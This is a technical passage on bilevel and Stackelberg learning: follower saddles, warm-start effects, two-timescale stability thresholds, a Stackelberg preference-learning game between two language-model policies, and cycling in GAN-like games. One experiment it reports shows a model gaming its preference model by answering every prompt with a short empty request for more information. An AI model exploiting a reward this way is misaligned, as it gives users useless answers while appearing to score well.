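Zhang and colleagues propose PROBE, an algorithm that also requires the follower's loss to have no direction of negative curvature. The follower runs gradient descent until the slope of its loss is small, and PROBE nudges it in a random direction. If the loss drops noticeably over the next steps, the follower was not at a minimum, and descent continues. Otherwise, PROBE accepts the point before the nudge. At (2, 0), with a step size of 0.1, a nudge of 0.01 grows by about 20% per step at first, so the follower gets close to √2 or −√2 within a few dozen steps.

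The leader then takes a step along the hypergradient, which PROBE computes using conjugate gradients with damping μ. In the example, a damping of 0.1 would make the leader stop at about 1.52 instead of 1.5, so the algorithm gradually reduces μ to zero.

With high probability, the best of the last T/2 leader steps has an error of order T^(−2/5), where the error is the squared size of the damped hypergradient plus the tolerance on the follower's solution. Making the error ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many leader steps. The number of follower steps in round t also grows, roughly as t^(8/5), so the total number of follower steps rises by a factor of about three million.

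The theorem assumes that every saddle has at least one direction of clearly negative curvature. Even with this assumption, it guarantees only a local minimum for the follower. If the loss has two local minima of different depths, the follower may converge to the shallower one, which is not a best response.

In the two-variable example, PROBE found the true solution from both starting points, while four earlier methods ended where the follower was not at a minimum. One starting point, (3, 0), puts the follower exactly on the ridge, where the slope is zero and plain gradient descent can't move it. A random starting point would almost never land there.

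The larger test fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. The leader set the weights on high-quality and low-quality training data, and the follower was the language model. The leader's loss failed to converge under two of the earlier methods, and PROBE reached a good solution faster than the other two earlier methods. These runs used a fixed number of follower steps and fixed damping instead of the schedules in the theorem.

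Replacing the nudged descent with plain gradient descent made the leader's loss worse, which suggests that the nudges help. It is less clear that they help by escaping saddles. A follower stuck at a saddle should have a higher loss, but the follower's loss appeared to be lower without the nudges. Getting stuck could still fit with this result if the leader had also shifted weight to data that are easier to fit. PROBE was also the fastest method on a digit-classification task with a convex follower, where there are no saddles.

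Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) set a less demanding target in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*. They study problems where the leader has no variable of its own and only chooses among the follower's minimisers. They look for points where the follower's slope is close to zero and no small move would lower the leader's cost much without raising the follower's loss. Their algorithm finds such points in polynomial time without assuming convexity. In one setting, making both errors ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps. However, the ridge in the previous example also meets these conditions, because both costs have zero slope at y = 0 when x is fixed at 2.

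### How training history breaks the tie

In practice, the training procedure determines which minimiser the follower reaches. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* distinguishes a cold start, which resets the follower to the same initial parameters after every leader update, from a warm start, which continues from its current parameters. The two give the same result if the follower's loss is strongly convex and the follower trains to convergence each time, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

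Arbel and Mairal use a selection map, φ(x, y), to give the point where the follower ends up if the leader plays x and the follower starts at y. The slope of the follower's objective must be zero at that point, and a follower that starts where the slope is already zero must stay there. The leader then minimises f(x, φ(x, y)) for the current y. This problem is well defined however many minimisers the follower's objective has.

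Under suitable conditions, the leader can still compute its influence when the Hessian is not invertible by using a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the Hessian in curved directions and gives zero in flat ones. For example, every point on the line y₁ + y₂ = x minimises the loss (y₁ + y₂ − x)². When x rises by 1, gradient descent raises y₁ and y₂ by ½ each, and the pseudo-inverse gives the same answer. Arbel and Mairal also show that unrolling approximately solves this game, and add a correction that removes the error from unrolling too few steps.

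The main condition is that the set of minimisers keeps its shape as x changes. The ridge example violates this condition at x = 0, where one minimum splits into two. The definition also allows the follower to stay on the ridge if it starts there, although almost every other starting point leads to a local minimum.

With a warm start, the follower's response can depend on the leader's earlier choices as well as the current one. Suppose the follower is a linear model with two weights, both starting at 0, and the leader chooses its only training example. The leader first chooses the input (1, 0) with target 1, and training moves the weights to (1, 0). The leader then switches to the input (0, 1), also with target 1. A warm-started follower continues from (1, 0), moves to (1, 1) and predicts both examples correctly. A cold-started follower restarts from (0, 0), moves to (0, 1) and gets the first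 example wrong. Both fit the current example perfectly, so they differ only because the warm-started follower kept the weights it learned from the first example.

*On Implicit Bias* reports the same effect on a larger scale. The leader designed one synthetic image, with a label that could mix all ten digits, to train a linear classifier to recognise 10,000 real handwritten digits. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the real images. It also includes results for ten synthetic images and for a second task, in which the leader tuned a network that transforms the training images.

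| How the follower was trained | One synthetic image | Ten synthetic images | Tuned transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| Retrained from scratch on the leader's final warm-start choice | 12.9% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The warm-started classifier did well because the synthetic images and labels kept changing, so it learned from the whole sequence. The final images contained little of that information, so the leader's choice looked excellent when tested with the follower it had trained with but was almost useless for training a new one.

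A reward model that keeps its weights between rounds of iterative RLHF also has a warm start, so its scores may depend on earlier outputs that are no longer in its training data. Two runs that reach the same policy by different routes may then end with different reward models. Retraining the reward model from scratch on the final data and comparing its scores with the original's would show how much the scores depend on that history.

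## Can a difference in learning speed produce leader–follower behaviour?

A difference in learning speed can produce leader–follower behaviour in a zero-sum game. If the follower learns fast enough compared with the leader, the only points that attract ordinary myopic updates are local Stackelberg equilibria, and the leader never has to compute a hypergradient. In a general-sum game, a fast follower stays close to its best response, but its speed doesn't make the leader anticipate that response.

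### How a fast follower keeps up

Two-timescale learning gives the players different learning rates. The timescale ratio τ is the follower's rate divided by the leader's, so at τ = 10 the follower moves ten times as far as the leader for the same slope. When τ is large, the follower has an almost fixed target and has nearly finished reacting by the time the leader has moved noticeably.

In the running example, the leader's cost is ½(x − 2)² + ½y² and the follower's is ½(y − x)². Suppose both players start at 0 and take tiny myopic steps. The leader moves at speed 2 − x and the follower at speed τ(x − y), so after a short time the follower trails by about (2 − x)/(τ − 1). When the leader reaches x = 1, the follower is at 0.89 if τ = 10 and at 0.99 if τ = 100. The gap shrinks to zero as the leader slows down near its stopping point.

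Engineers used this idea long before machine learning. The currents in a robot arm's motors change much faster than the arm moves, so they can analyse the arm as if the currents had already settled. Singular perturbation theory formalises this approach. Engineers analyse the fast part with the slow variables frozen, then the slow part with the fast variables settled. Vivek Borkar extended the approach to noisy updates in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (1997). In his setting, both learning rates shrink towards zero, which averages out the noise, and the leader's shrinks faster. For example, if the rates at step k are 1/k for the leader and 1/k^0.6 for the follower, τ is k^0.4, which reaches 251 after a million steps and keeps growing.

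Konda and Tsitsiklis applied this to reinforcement learning in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2000), with the critic as the fast learner so that the slow actor receives nearly up-to-date values. Heusel and colleagues applied it to image generation in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), using separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator, and claimed convergence to a local Nash equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff point out in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) that the argument guarantees this only if training starts near a Nash equilibrium. They also warn that an ever-growing ratio between the learning rates works badly in practice, because the fast player settles too soon and the slow one stops making progress.

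### A test for stability

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines the local minmax point, a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium for zero-sum games. Let f be the quantity that the leader tries to lower and the follower tries to raise. At a local minmax point, the follower can't raise f by a small move. If the leader makes a small move, the follower has a reply that keeps f at least as high as before, within a distance that shrinks to zero as the leader's move does.

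With one parameter each, f near a stationary point at (0, 0) looks like

½ax² + bxy + ½cy²

plus a constant. Here a and c are the curvatures in x and y, and b measures how much each player affects the other's slope. The point is a strict local minmax point if c < 0 and a − b²/c > 0. The first condition puts the follower at a maximum. The second makes the hyper-objective curve upwards, since the follower's best response is y = −(b/c)x. A strict Nash equilibrium needs a > 0 in place of the second condition. This is more demanding, because −b²/c is never negative when c is negative.

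Under myopic gradient steps, the leader moves at speed −(ax + by) and the follower at speed τ(bx + cy). Flipping the signs and collecting the coefficients gives the matrix

J = [a, b; −τb, −τc],

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Its trace is a − τc and its determinant is τ(b² − ac). If both are positive, small deviations die out and the point attracts nearby starting points. A negative determinant means that some direction leads away from the point, as at a saddle. If the determinant is positive but the trace is negative, every nearby path eventually moves away. The ratio τ can change the sign of the trace but not of the determinant.

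Two games show what this means for training:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| f (x lowers it, y raises it) | −½x² + 2xy − ½y² | (3/2)x² + 2xy + ½y² |
| Is (0, 0) a local minmax point? | Yes | No |
| Trace | τ − 1 | 3 − τ |
| Determinant | 3τ | τ |
| (0, 0) attracts when | τ > 1 | τ < 3 |

In the first game, the follower's best response is y = 2x. Substituting it into f gives a hyper-objective of (3/2)x², so x = 0 is the leader's best choice. But if y stays at 0, f is −½x², and the leader gains by moving away from 0. The players therefore converge only if the follower adjusts y fast enough to counter this. At τ = 1, the trace is zero and they circle the equilibrium. The earlier example of a Stackelberg equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium has −y² in place of −½y², which lowers the threshold to ½, so equal learning rates were enough for convergence there.

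In the second game, y = 0 is the follower's worst choice when x = 0, because f is then ½y² and any move by the follower raises it. The point (0, 0) still attracts both players at τ = 1, because the leader reacts strongly enough to cancel the follower's gains. If the leader always played its best response, x = −(2/3)y, then f would be −y²/6 and the follower would do best to stay at 0. So (0, 0) is an equilibrium of the game with the roles reversed. Above τ = 3, the follower moves too fast for the leader to cancel its gains, and the point becomes unstable.

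With more parameters, a stable point may not be an equilibrium under either order. A four-parameter game from Fiez and Ratliff, with its free constant set to 4, is

f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁² − ½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

The first pair of parameters is stable when τ is below 2, and the second when τ is above ½. At τ = 1, training therefore settles at a point where the follower could gain by moving y₁, and reversing the order of play doesn't help either. Fiez and Ratliff also built a game with both a false end point and true Nash equilibria, and trained on it from one starting position at several values of τ. Training reached the false point at τ = 0.75, circled it at τ = 2, and went to a Nash equilibrium at τ = 5 and τ = 12.

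### The threshold is finite but unknown

Jin and colleagues proved that, as τ tends to infinity, the stable end points of gradient training become exactly the local minmax points, apart from some degenerate cases. In practice, however, training has to use a finite ratio.

Fiez and Ratliff proved that a finite ratio of learning speeds, τ, is enough. Suppose f is smooth and the curvature matrices of the follower's objective and the hyper-objective are invertible at a stationary point. Then the point is a strict local minmax point if and only if there is a finite τ* such that it is stable for every τ above τ*. They also proved that a point that is stable at τ = 1 but isn't a strict local minmax point is unstable at every ratio above some other finite value. Nash equilibria that meet the second-order conditions strictly are stable at every ratio.

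No single ratio works for every game, because the threshold depends on the game and can be arbitrarily high. For f = −50x² + 11xy − ½y², the point (0, 0) is a strict local minmax point but is stable only when τ exceeds 100, and other coefficients raise the threshold further. In principle, a developer can calculate the threshold τ* exactly as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a particular matrix. But the number of rows in that matrix is the product of the two parameter counts, or 10¹² for two networks with a million parameters each, and its entries depend on the curvature at the equilibrium that training is supposed to find. In practice, a developer has to tune the ratio by trial and error.

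The thresholds so far assume tiny steps. In the first game at τ = 1, a leader's learning rate of 0.1 turns the circle into an outward spiral that grows by about 1.5% per step. At τ = 2, the same learning rate makes the spiral shrink by about 2% per step, but with a learning rate above 1/6 the players diverge even though τ exceeds the threshold.

A very large ratio makes training slow. As τ grows, one eigenvalue of J in the first game approaches 3, which is the curvature of the hyper-objective, and the other grows like τ. The leader then behaves as if it were descending its hyper-objective, which is what we want. But to keep the follower's steps from overshooting, the leader's learning rate has to stay below about 2/τ. At τ = 1,000, the leader can cover only about 0.6% of the remaining distance per step. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026)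 studies noisy updates for followers that meet the PL condition and finds that a fixed ratio is suboptimal, even if a developer tunes the ratio and the step sizes to the problem.

These results are also local. They show which points attract training that starts nearby, but the neighbourhood may be tiny, and they don't rule out cycles elsewhere. The ratio of learning rates can also determine which equilibrium training reaches. Fiez and Ratliff started training from (−10, −2) in a two-parameter game with several equilibria. It reached a distant Nash equilibrium at (10.57, −8.95) when the rates were equal, and a nearby Stackelberg equilibrium at (−11.03, −11.03) when the follower learned faster.

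### Followers with flat directions

The theorems also require the follower's objective to curve in every direction of the follower's parameters at the equilibrium, so they don't cover an overparameterised follower with flat directions. The simplest example without this curvature is f = xy, which has a local minmax point at (0, 0) but is flat in y. The trace of the Jacobian is zero for every ratio τ, so changing τ alters how fast the players circle (0, 0) but never makes them converge to it.

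*Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) combines two learning speeds with the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using that slope. On f = xy this shrinks the distance to (0, 0), whereas plain gradient steps increase it. For a large enough speed ratio τ and a suitable step size, the method can settle at many local minmax points where the follower's curvature matrix isn't invertible. It also avoids points that clearly fail the second-order conditions, except from a set of starting points with zero volume. The allowed step sizes depend on properties of the equilibrium that are hard to check in advance.

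### Why speed is not enough in general-sum games

A difference in learning speed can produce leader–follower behaviour in zero-sum games because of the envelope theorem. If F(x) is the maximum of f(x, y) over y, then the slope of F equals the slope of f in x with y held at its best value. A small change in y has no first-order effect at a maximum, so the reaction term in the hypergradient vanishes. In the first game, if x rises from 1 to 1.1 while y stays at its best response of 2, f rises by 0.295. If y also moves to its new best response, 2.2, f rises by 0.315. The reaction adds only 0.02, and it would add a hundred times less if the step were ten times smaller. A myopic leader facing a fast follower therefore follows a slope very close to that of F.

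In a general-sum game, the follower's best response minimises its own loss but is not an optimum of the leader's loss, so the follower's reaction can affect the leader's loss to first order. At the Stackelberg equilibrium (1, 1) of the running example, the leader's loss is 1. Raising x by 0.1 lowers it to 0.905 if y stays fixed, but it rises to 1.01 once the follower moves to 1.1. The reaction adds 0.105, more than the 0.095 the leader gained.

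A faster follower doesn't help, because the myopic leader ignores how the follower responds to its moves. In the running example, the leader's slope is x − 2 whatever y is, so the pair still ends at the Nash equilibrium, (2, 2), at every speed ratio. In general, myopic updates can stop only where both myopic gradients are zero. Multiplying the follower's speed by τ can change which of these points are stable, but it can't move them or create new ones. These points include the Stackelberg equilibria in a zero-sum game, but not the Stackelberg equilibrium of the running example, (1, 1).

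This matters for a policy and its reward model, which are not opponents. Retraining the reward model quickly keeps its scores current, but gives the policy no information about how the policy's outputs will change those scores.

### Adding the missing term

Fiez and colleagues use both speed and the reaction term. With α as the leader's learning rate, their update is

x ← x − α[∇x f − (∇²yx g)ᵀ (∇²yy g)⁻¹ ∇y f],

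y ← y − τα ∇y g.

The follower is still myopic, and it still has to learn fast for the leader's formula to be accurate. In the theory, τ grows without limit, as it does in Borkar's.

In the running example, the leader's corrected slope is (x − 2) + y. This slope and the follower's slope are both zero only at (1, 1), the Stackelberg equilibrium. The matrix for these updates has trace 1 + τ and determinant 2τ, which are both positive for every ratio τ > 0, so the equilibrium is attracting at every ratio.

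The correction also helps in zero-sum games while the follower is still catching up. In the first game, the leader's corrected slope is 3x, which doesn't depend on y, so the leader moves toward 0 at any ratio. In the second game, the corrected slope is −x, so the leader moves away from the false end point at any ratio. Fiez and colleagues prove more generally that, in zero-sum games, the only stable stationary points of their rule are Stackelberg equilibria.

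For general-sum games they prove something weaker. If training starts close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium, the noise averages to zero, and the learning rates shrink at suitable rates, then both players converge to it with probability 1. They also bound the probability of being near the equilibrium after a finite number of steps. But their rule may cycle, and it may settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria. For example, take

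f(x, y) = 2xy − (5/2)y² for the leader,

g(x, y) = xy − ½y² for the follower.

Both slopes are zero at (0, 0), and the formula gives dy*/dx = 1. But y = 0 is the follower's worst choice when x = 0, and the leader's cost along y = x is −½x², so x = 0 is the leader's worst choice too. The updates have trace 2 − τ and determinant τ, so both players converge to this point from nearby whenever τ is below 2. The hypergradient formula only requires the follower's slope to be zero, so it still applies at this point, but a faster follower, with τ above 2, makes the point unstable.

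### Generators and discriminators

Fiez and Ratliff tested different learning-rate ratios on two image sets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and CelebA (celebrity faces). They fixed the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and set the discriminator's to 1, 2, 4 or 8 times that. They scored the generated images with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images; lower scores are better. The table gives averages over three runs after 300,000 updates, with the weaker of two penalties on the discriminator and a heavily averaged generator.

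| τ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.40 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.45 | 5.21 |

Most of the improvement came from doubling the discriminator's speed, and raising the speed ratio τ from 4 to 8 made the images slightly worse. A toy version shows why a moderate ratio can be best. The generator outputs one number, every real example is 0, and the discriminator has a single weight with a penalty of strength 0.3. The distance to equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 0.15 per unit of training time at τ = 1, 1.2 at τ = 8 and 1.07 at τ = 16. The players converge faster at τ = 8 than at τ = 16, even though they still oscillate at τ = 8 and no longer do at τ = 16.

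The image experiments are good evidence that the ratio τ is worth tuning, but they don't test the threshold theorem. Fiez and Ratliff prove that the equilibrium is stable at every ratio when training uses this kind of penalty and the generator can match the data exactly. Under those conditions, a higher τ could speed up training, but there would be no unstable equilibrium for it to stabilise. Because they raised τ by raising the discriminator's learning rate, some of the gain may also come from the discriminator learning more in the same number of updates.

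Adaptive optimisers rescale each player's steps according to its own past gradients, so the players' relative speeds drift during training and may not match the ratio the developer set. *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (2026), citing earlier work by Yang and colleagues, warns that such methods can fail to converge unless the initial ratio is carefully chosen. It proposes an algorithm that controls the relative speeds explicitly.

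### A game between two language-model policies

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) applies two-timescale learning to language models. The leader is a policy that answers a prompt, and the follower is a policy that reads the prompt and the answer, then writes a second answer. A fixed preference model compares the two answers. The leader maximises the probability that its answer wins, the follower minimises it, and penalties keep both policies close to a reference model. Because the follower minimises the same objective that the leader maximises, the envelope theorem applies, and the leader's gradient needs no term for the follower's reaction.

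The game is meant for preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so no answer beats both others. The follower can always reply with the answer that beats the leader's. Against that reply, A wins 40% of comparisons, B wins 35% and C wins 25%, so the leader plays A and the follower replies with C. If two policies moved simultaneously, each would randomise at the Nash equilibrium, choosing A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The leader gains nothing from randomising here, unlike in the earlier commitment game where it gained by tossing a coin, because the follower sees the actual answer before replying.

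The guarantee for this game covers the average of the policies over training, not the final policies. It also assumes that each policy stores a separate probability for every answer. This makes the objective concave in the leader's policy and convex in the follower's, which may not hold when the policies are neural networks.

In the main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters, using a preference model built from five attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The leader's answers beat the original model's in 73% of comparisons and tied with those of Nash-MD-PG, a method that aims for the Nash equilibrium. The follower's answers beat the original model's in 80% of comparisons and Nash-MD-PG's in 59%. Having a draft to improve on doesn't fully explain the follower's gain. When Nash-MD-PG revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49% of comparisons,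 whereas the trained follower's revisions of the same answers won 60%.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the leader's score rose from 67% to 72%, but the follower's fell to 62%. The untrained model's score fell by a similar amount when given the follower's prompt, so the longer prompt may be responsible.

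To save memory, one network plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. The roles therefore can't have separate learning rates, so the learning-rate ratio κ becomes a weight on the follower's part of the loss. The table shows how often, in percent, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on validation prompts, for two model sizes.

| κ | Leader, 0.5 billion | Follower, 0.5 billion | Leader, 1.5 billion | Follower, 1.5 billion |
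|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| 2 | – | – | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| 3 | – | – | 77.1 | 80.3 |
| 4 | – | – | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 71.0 | 78.3 | – | – |

A moderate weight helped the smaller model's follower, but the leader scored best at κ = 1 for both model sizes. The larger model's high scores at κ = 1 are misleading because it had learned to answer every prompt with a short, empty request for more information, which the preference model rewarded for being brief and simple.

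These results support training a model to revise answers more than they support the theory of two learning speeds, because the scores measure success against the original model, not distance from the Stackelberg equilibrium. κ also acts more like a weight than a speed, since in a shared network it changes how much each update favours the follower over the leader. If the follower were a separate network, multiplying its loss by κ would hardly change how fast it learned, because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its typical recent size.

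## Why do gradient learners circle instead of settling?

Two gradient learners can circle when each one's slope depends on the other's position, but with opposite signs. The simplest example is f = xy, where the leader chooses x to lower f and the follower chooses y to raise it. Both slopes are zero only at (0, 0). If the players start at (1, 0), the follower raises y because x is positive. The leader then lowers x because y is positive. Once x is negative, the follower lowers y, and once y is negative, the leader raises x, which takes both players back to the start.

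With tiny steps, x changes at rate −y and y changes at rate x. The squared distance from the solution, x² + y², therefore changes at rate 2x·(−y) + 2y·x = 0, so the players circle the solution and never get closer to it.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Real training takes steps of some finite size η. If both players update simultaneously, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. This moves them along the tangent of the circle, so they land slightly outside it. Each step multiplies their distance from the center by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or about 64% in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but can't reverse it. If step t has size 1/t, for example, the distance still grows, but by a factor of less than 1.92 in total.

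If the players take turns, the follower updates y to y + ηx using the new x. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found that these updates preserve a quantity, which in this game is x² + y² − ηxy. This keeps the players on an ellipse as long as η is below 2. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the solution stays between 0.98 and 1.03. Bailey and colleagues note that neural-network training already commonly alternates, because alternating avoids storing a copy of the old parameters.

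### How a game's second derivatives split into pull and rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, explain circling with a matrix of second derivatives. Take the slope of each player's own loss in its own parameters, then differentiate every slope with respect to every parameter. With one parameter each, a leader's loss f and a follower's loss g, this gives

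H = [∂²f/∂x², ∂²f/∂x∂y; ∂²g/∂y∂x, ∂²g/∂y²],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, S = ½(H + Hᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(H − Hᵀ). Near a stationary point, S pulls the players in or pushes them out. A moves them at right angles to their displacement from the point, so it turns them without changing their distance. In the game f = xy, the follower's loss is −xy, so H = [0, 1; −1, 0]. S is zero and only rotation remains.

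When all the parameters share a single loss, H is the ordinary Hessian, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so A is zero. Small gradient steps then keep lowering the loss, so they can't return to an earlier point, where the loss was higher.

Rotation and conflict are different properties of a game. Balduzzi and colleagues give a zero-sum game with no rotation, in which one player's loss is x² + y² and the other's is −(x² + y²). They also give a game that is pure rotation but not zero-sum, with losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y for fixed numbers a and b. In that game, the players circle the point (a, b).

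An antisymmetric part doesn't always produce circling either. In the running example, H = [1, 0; −1, 1], so A is not zero. But the paths don't circle, because the myopic leader's slope doesn't depend on y, so the follower adjusts to the leader while the leader never reacts. When each player has one parameter, paths spiral only if the two cross-derivatives (the off-diagonal entries of H) have opposite signs and are large enough relative to the difference between the players' own curvatures.

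Strong rotation slows training even when the players converge. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, which combine a weak pull toward the solution with a strong rotation around it. Each simultaneous gradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − 2η + 101η². The players diverge if η exceeds about 0.02, and even the best η shrinks the distance by only 0.5% per step. Without the 10xy terms, one step of size 1 would reach the solution. In their runs, the players converged extremely slowly at η = 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1.

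The split describes the game only near one point at a time. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that splitting the matrix does not generally split the game itself into one game of pure pull and another of pure rotation.

### The smallest generator and discriminator

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found that the earlier toy generator and discriminator follow the same circle when there is no penalty. They call this two-parameter generative adversarial network (GAN) the Dirac-GAN. The generator outputs θ, which should be 0. The discriminator gives a number z the score ψz, where a high score means "generated". It adjusts ψ to raise −log(1 + e^(−ψθ)), and the generator adjusts θ to lower it. Near (0, 0), this quantity is approximately ½ψθ plus a constant, so the game is approximately f = xy multiplied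 by ½. In the limit of tiny steps, θ² + ψ² stays exactly constant at any distance from the solution.

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1. The discriminator learns a positive slope, which makes smaller numbers look more real, so the generator lowers its output. The correct output is 0, but when the generator reaches it, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the output below 0. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the output rises and overshoots 0 again.

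Updating the discriminator several times for each generator update, or giving it a faster learning rate, doesn't make training settle, because nothing in this training flattens the discriminator once the generator is perfect. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same problem arises with real images, which occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The discriminator isn't penalized for having a slope that points off that surface. Nagarajan and Kolter showed earlier that training can settle if it starts near the equilibrium and the real and generated data spread over the whole space.

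### Poincaré recurrence

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied zero-sum games in which each player randomises over a finite list of actions. They proved that in these games almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence except in trivial cases.

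The theorem assumes continuous time and a Nash equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability. It covers a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Here "leader" means the best strategy so far, not the leader of a game. A player using such a rule adds up what each action would have earned, then plays the mix of actions that maximises this total minus a penalty. Different penalties give different rules, including a form of gradient ascent.

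Learning preserves volume in the space of differences between the actions' totals, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but can't collapse to a single point. Another quantity, which plays the role of x² + y² in the bilinear game, stays constant, so the path can't escape to infinity. The proof combines these facts with Henri Poincaré's 1890 theorem that almost every path of a bounded, volume-preserving system keeps returning close to where it started.

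The theorem applies to the earlier example in which people's preferences among three answers form a cycle, because the Nash equilibrium there gives every answer a positive probability. Two policies that learned by such a rule, with no penalty for moving away from a reference model, would almost never settle. Yet each policy's average shortfall against the best fixed policy would still shrink in proportion to 1/t, so good average performance is not evidence that training has converged.

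Players gradually abandon any action that isn't part of an equilibrium and cycle among the rest. For example, if we add to rock-paper-scissors a fourth move that loses to the other three, both players gradually stop playing it and then circle among rock, paper and scissors. The players settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

### What the remedies achieve on the bilinear game

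The table compares the main remedies on f = xy. The players start at (1, 0), a distance of 1 from the solution, and make 100 updates with η = 0.1.

| Method | Distance after 100 updates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | None |
| Alternating steps | 1.02 | None |
| Average of the alternating steps | 0.19 | A running average of the parameters |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | A second gradient per update |
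| Optimistic steps | 0.61 | Storing one old gradient |
| Penalty of ½y² on the follower | 0.008 | A changed game |
| The same penalty, with a hypergradient leader | 0.0003 | A linear system to solve per update |

These figures are for exact gradients and a single step size, so the ranking can change in other conditions.

### Averaging the path

When a path circles the solution, the average of its points lies near the solution. On f = xy, the average of t alternating steps is at most about 2/(ηt) from the solution. With η = 0.1, that bound is 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that averaging fails for simultaneous steps in this game, because the path spirals outward exponentially, too fast for averaging to compensate.

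Simultaneous steps do better when the choices are probabilities, because these can't grow without limit, but alternation still seems to help. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that, in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the error of the average falls in proportion to 1/T after T alternating steps. They also computed worst cases numerically in a broader class of games, for runs of up to 50 steps, and simultaneous updates appeared to improve only in proportion to 1/√T. At those rates, making the error ten times smaller takes 10 times as many alternating steps but 100 times as many simultaneous ones.

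These guarantees require a loss that is convex in the leader's choice and concave in the follower's. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and a network with averaged weights may not behave like an average of the original networks. Gidel and colleagues still found that averaging often helped when they trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They measured the inception score, which is higher for varied, recognisable images. The table gives the best scores for their larger generator, averaged over five runs.

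| Updates | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Alternating, five discriminator updates per generator update | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Extragradient | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| Optimistic | 7.98 | 8.18 |

With a smaller generator, averaging lowered the simultaneous method's score from 6.05 to 5.85 and left the extragradient method's score unchanged at 6.38. The scores measure image quality, so they don't show directly how much the parameters oscillated.

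### Looking one step ahead

On f = xy, extragradient's trial step takes y to y + ηx. The leader uses the slope there for its real step, which gives

x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy.

The extra −η²x pulls x towards zero, and a matching term in the follower's update does the same to y. Each update multiplies the squared distance from zero by 1 − η² + η⁴, so with η = 0.1 the distance falls to about 61% of its starting value in 100 updates. Larger steps can shrink the distance much faster, by 13% per update at η = 0.7, but at η = 1 it stops shrinking.

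Optimistic steps have a similar effect but need only one gradient per update, because they use the previous slope to predict the next one. Each player moves by −2η times its current slope plus η times its previous slope. On f = xy, this makes almost as much progress as extragradient with half the gradient computations.

A method that works on f = xy may fail on other games. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that some nearly bilinear games have attracting cycles that both methods fail to escape.

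### Adding a pull to the game

Adding a penalty to the follower's objective changes the game so that ordinary gradient steps converge. If the follower maximizes xy − ½γy² instead of xy, its gradient gains a term −γy that acts like friction, and the players spiral into (0, 0).

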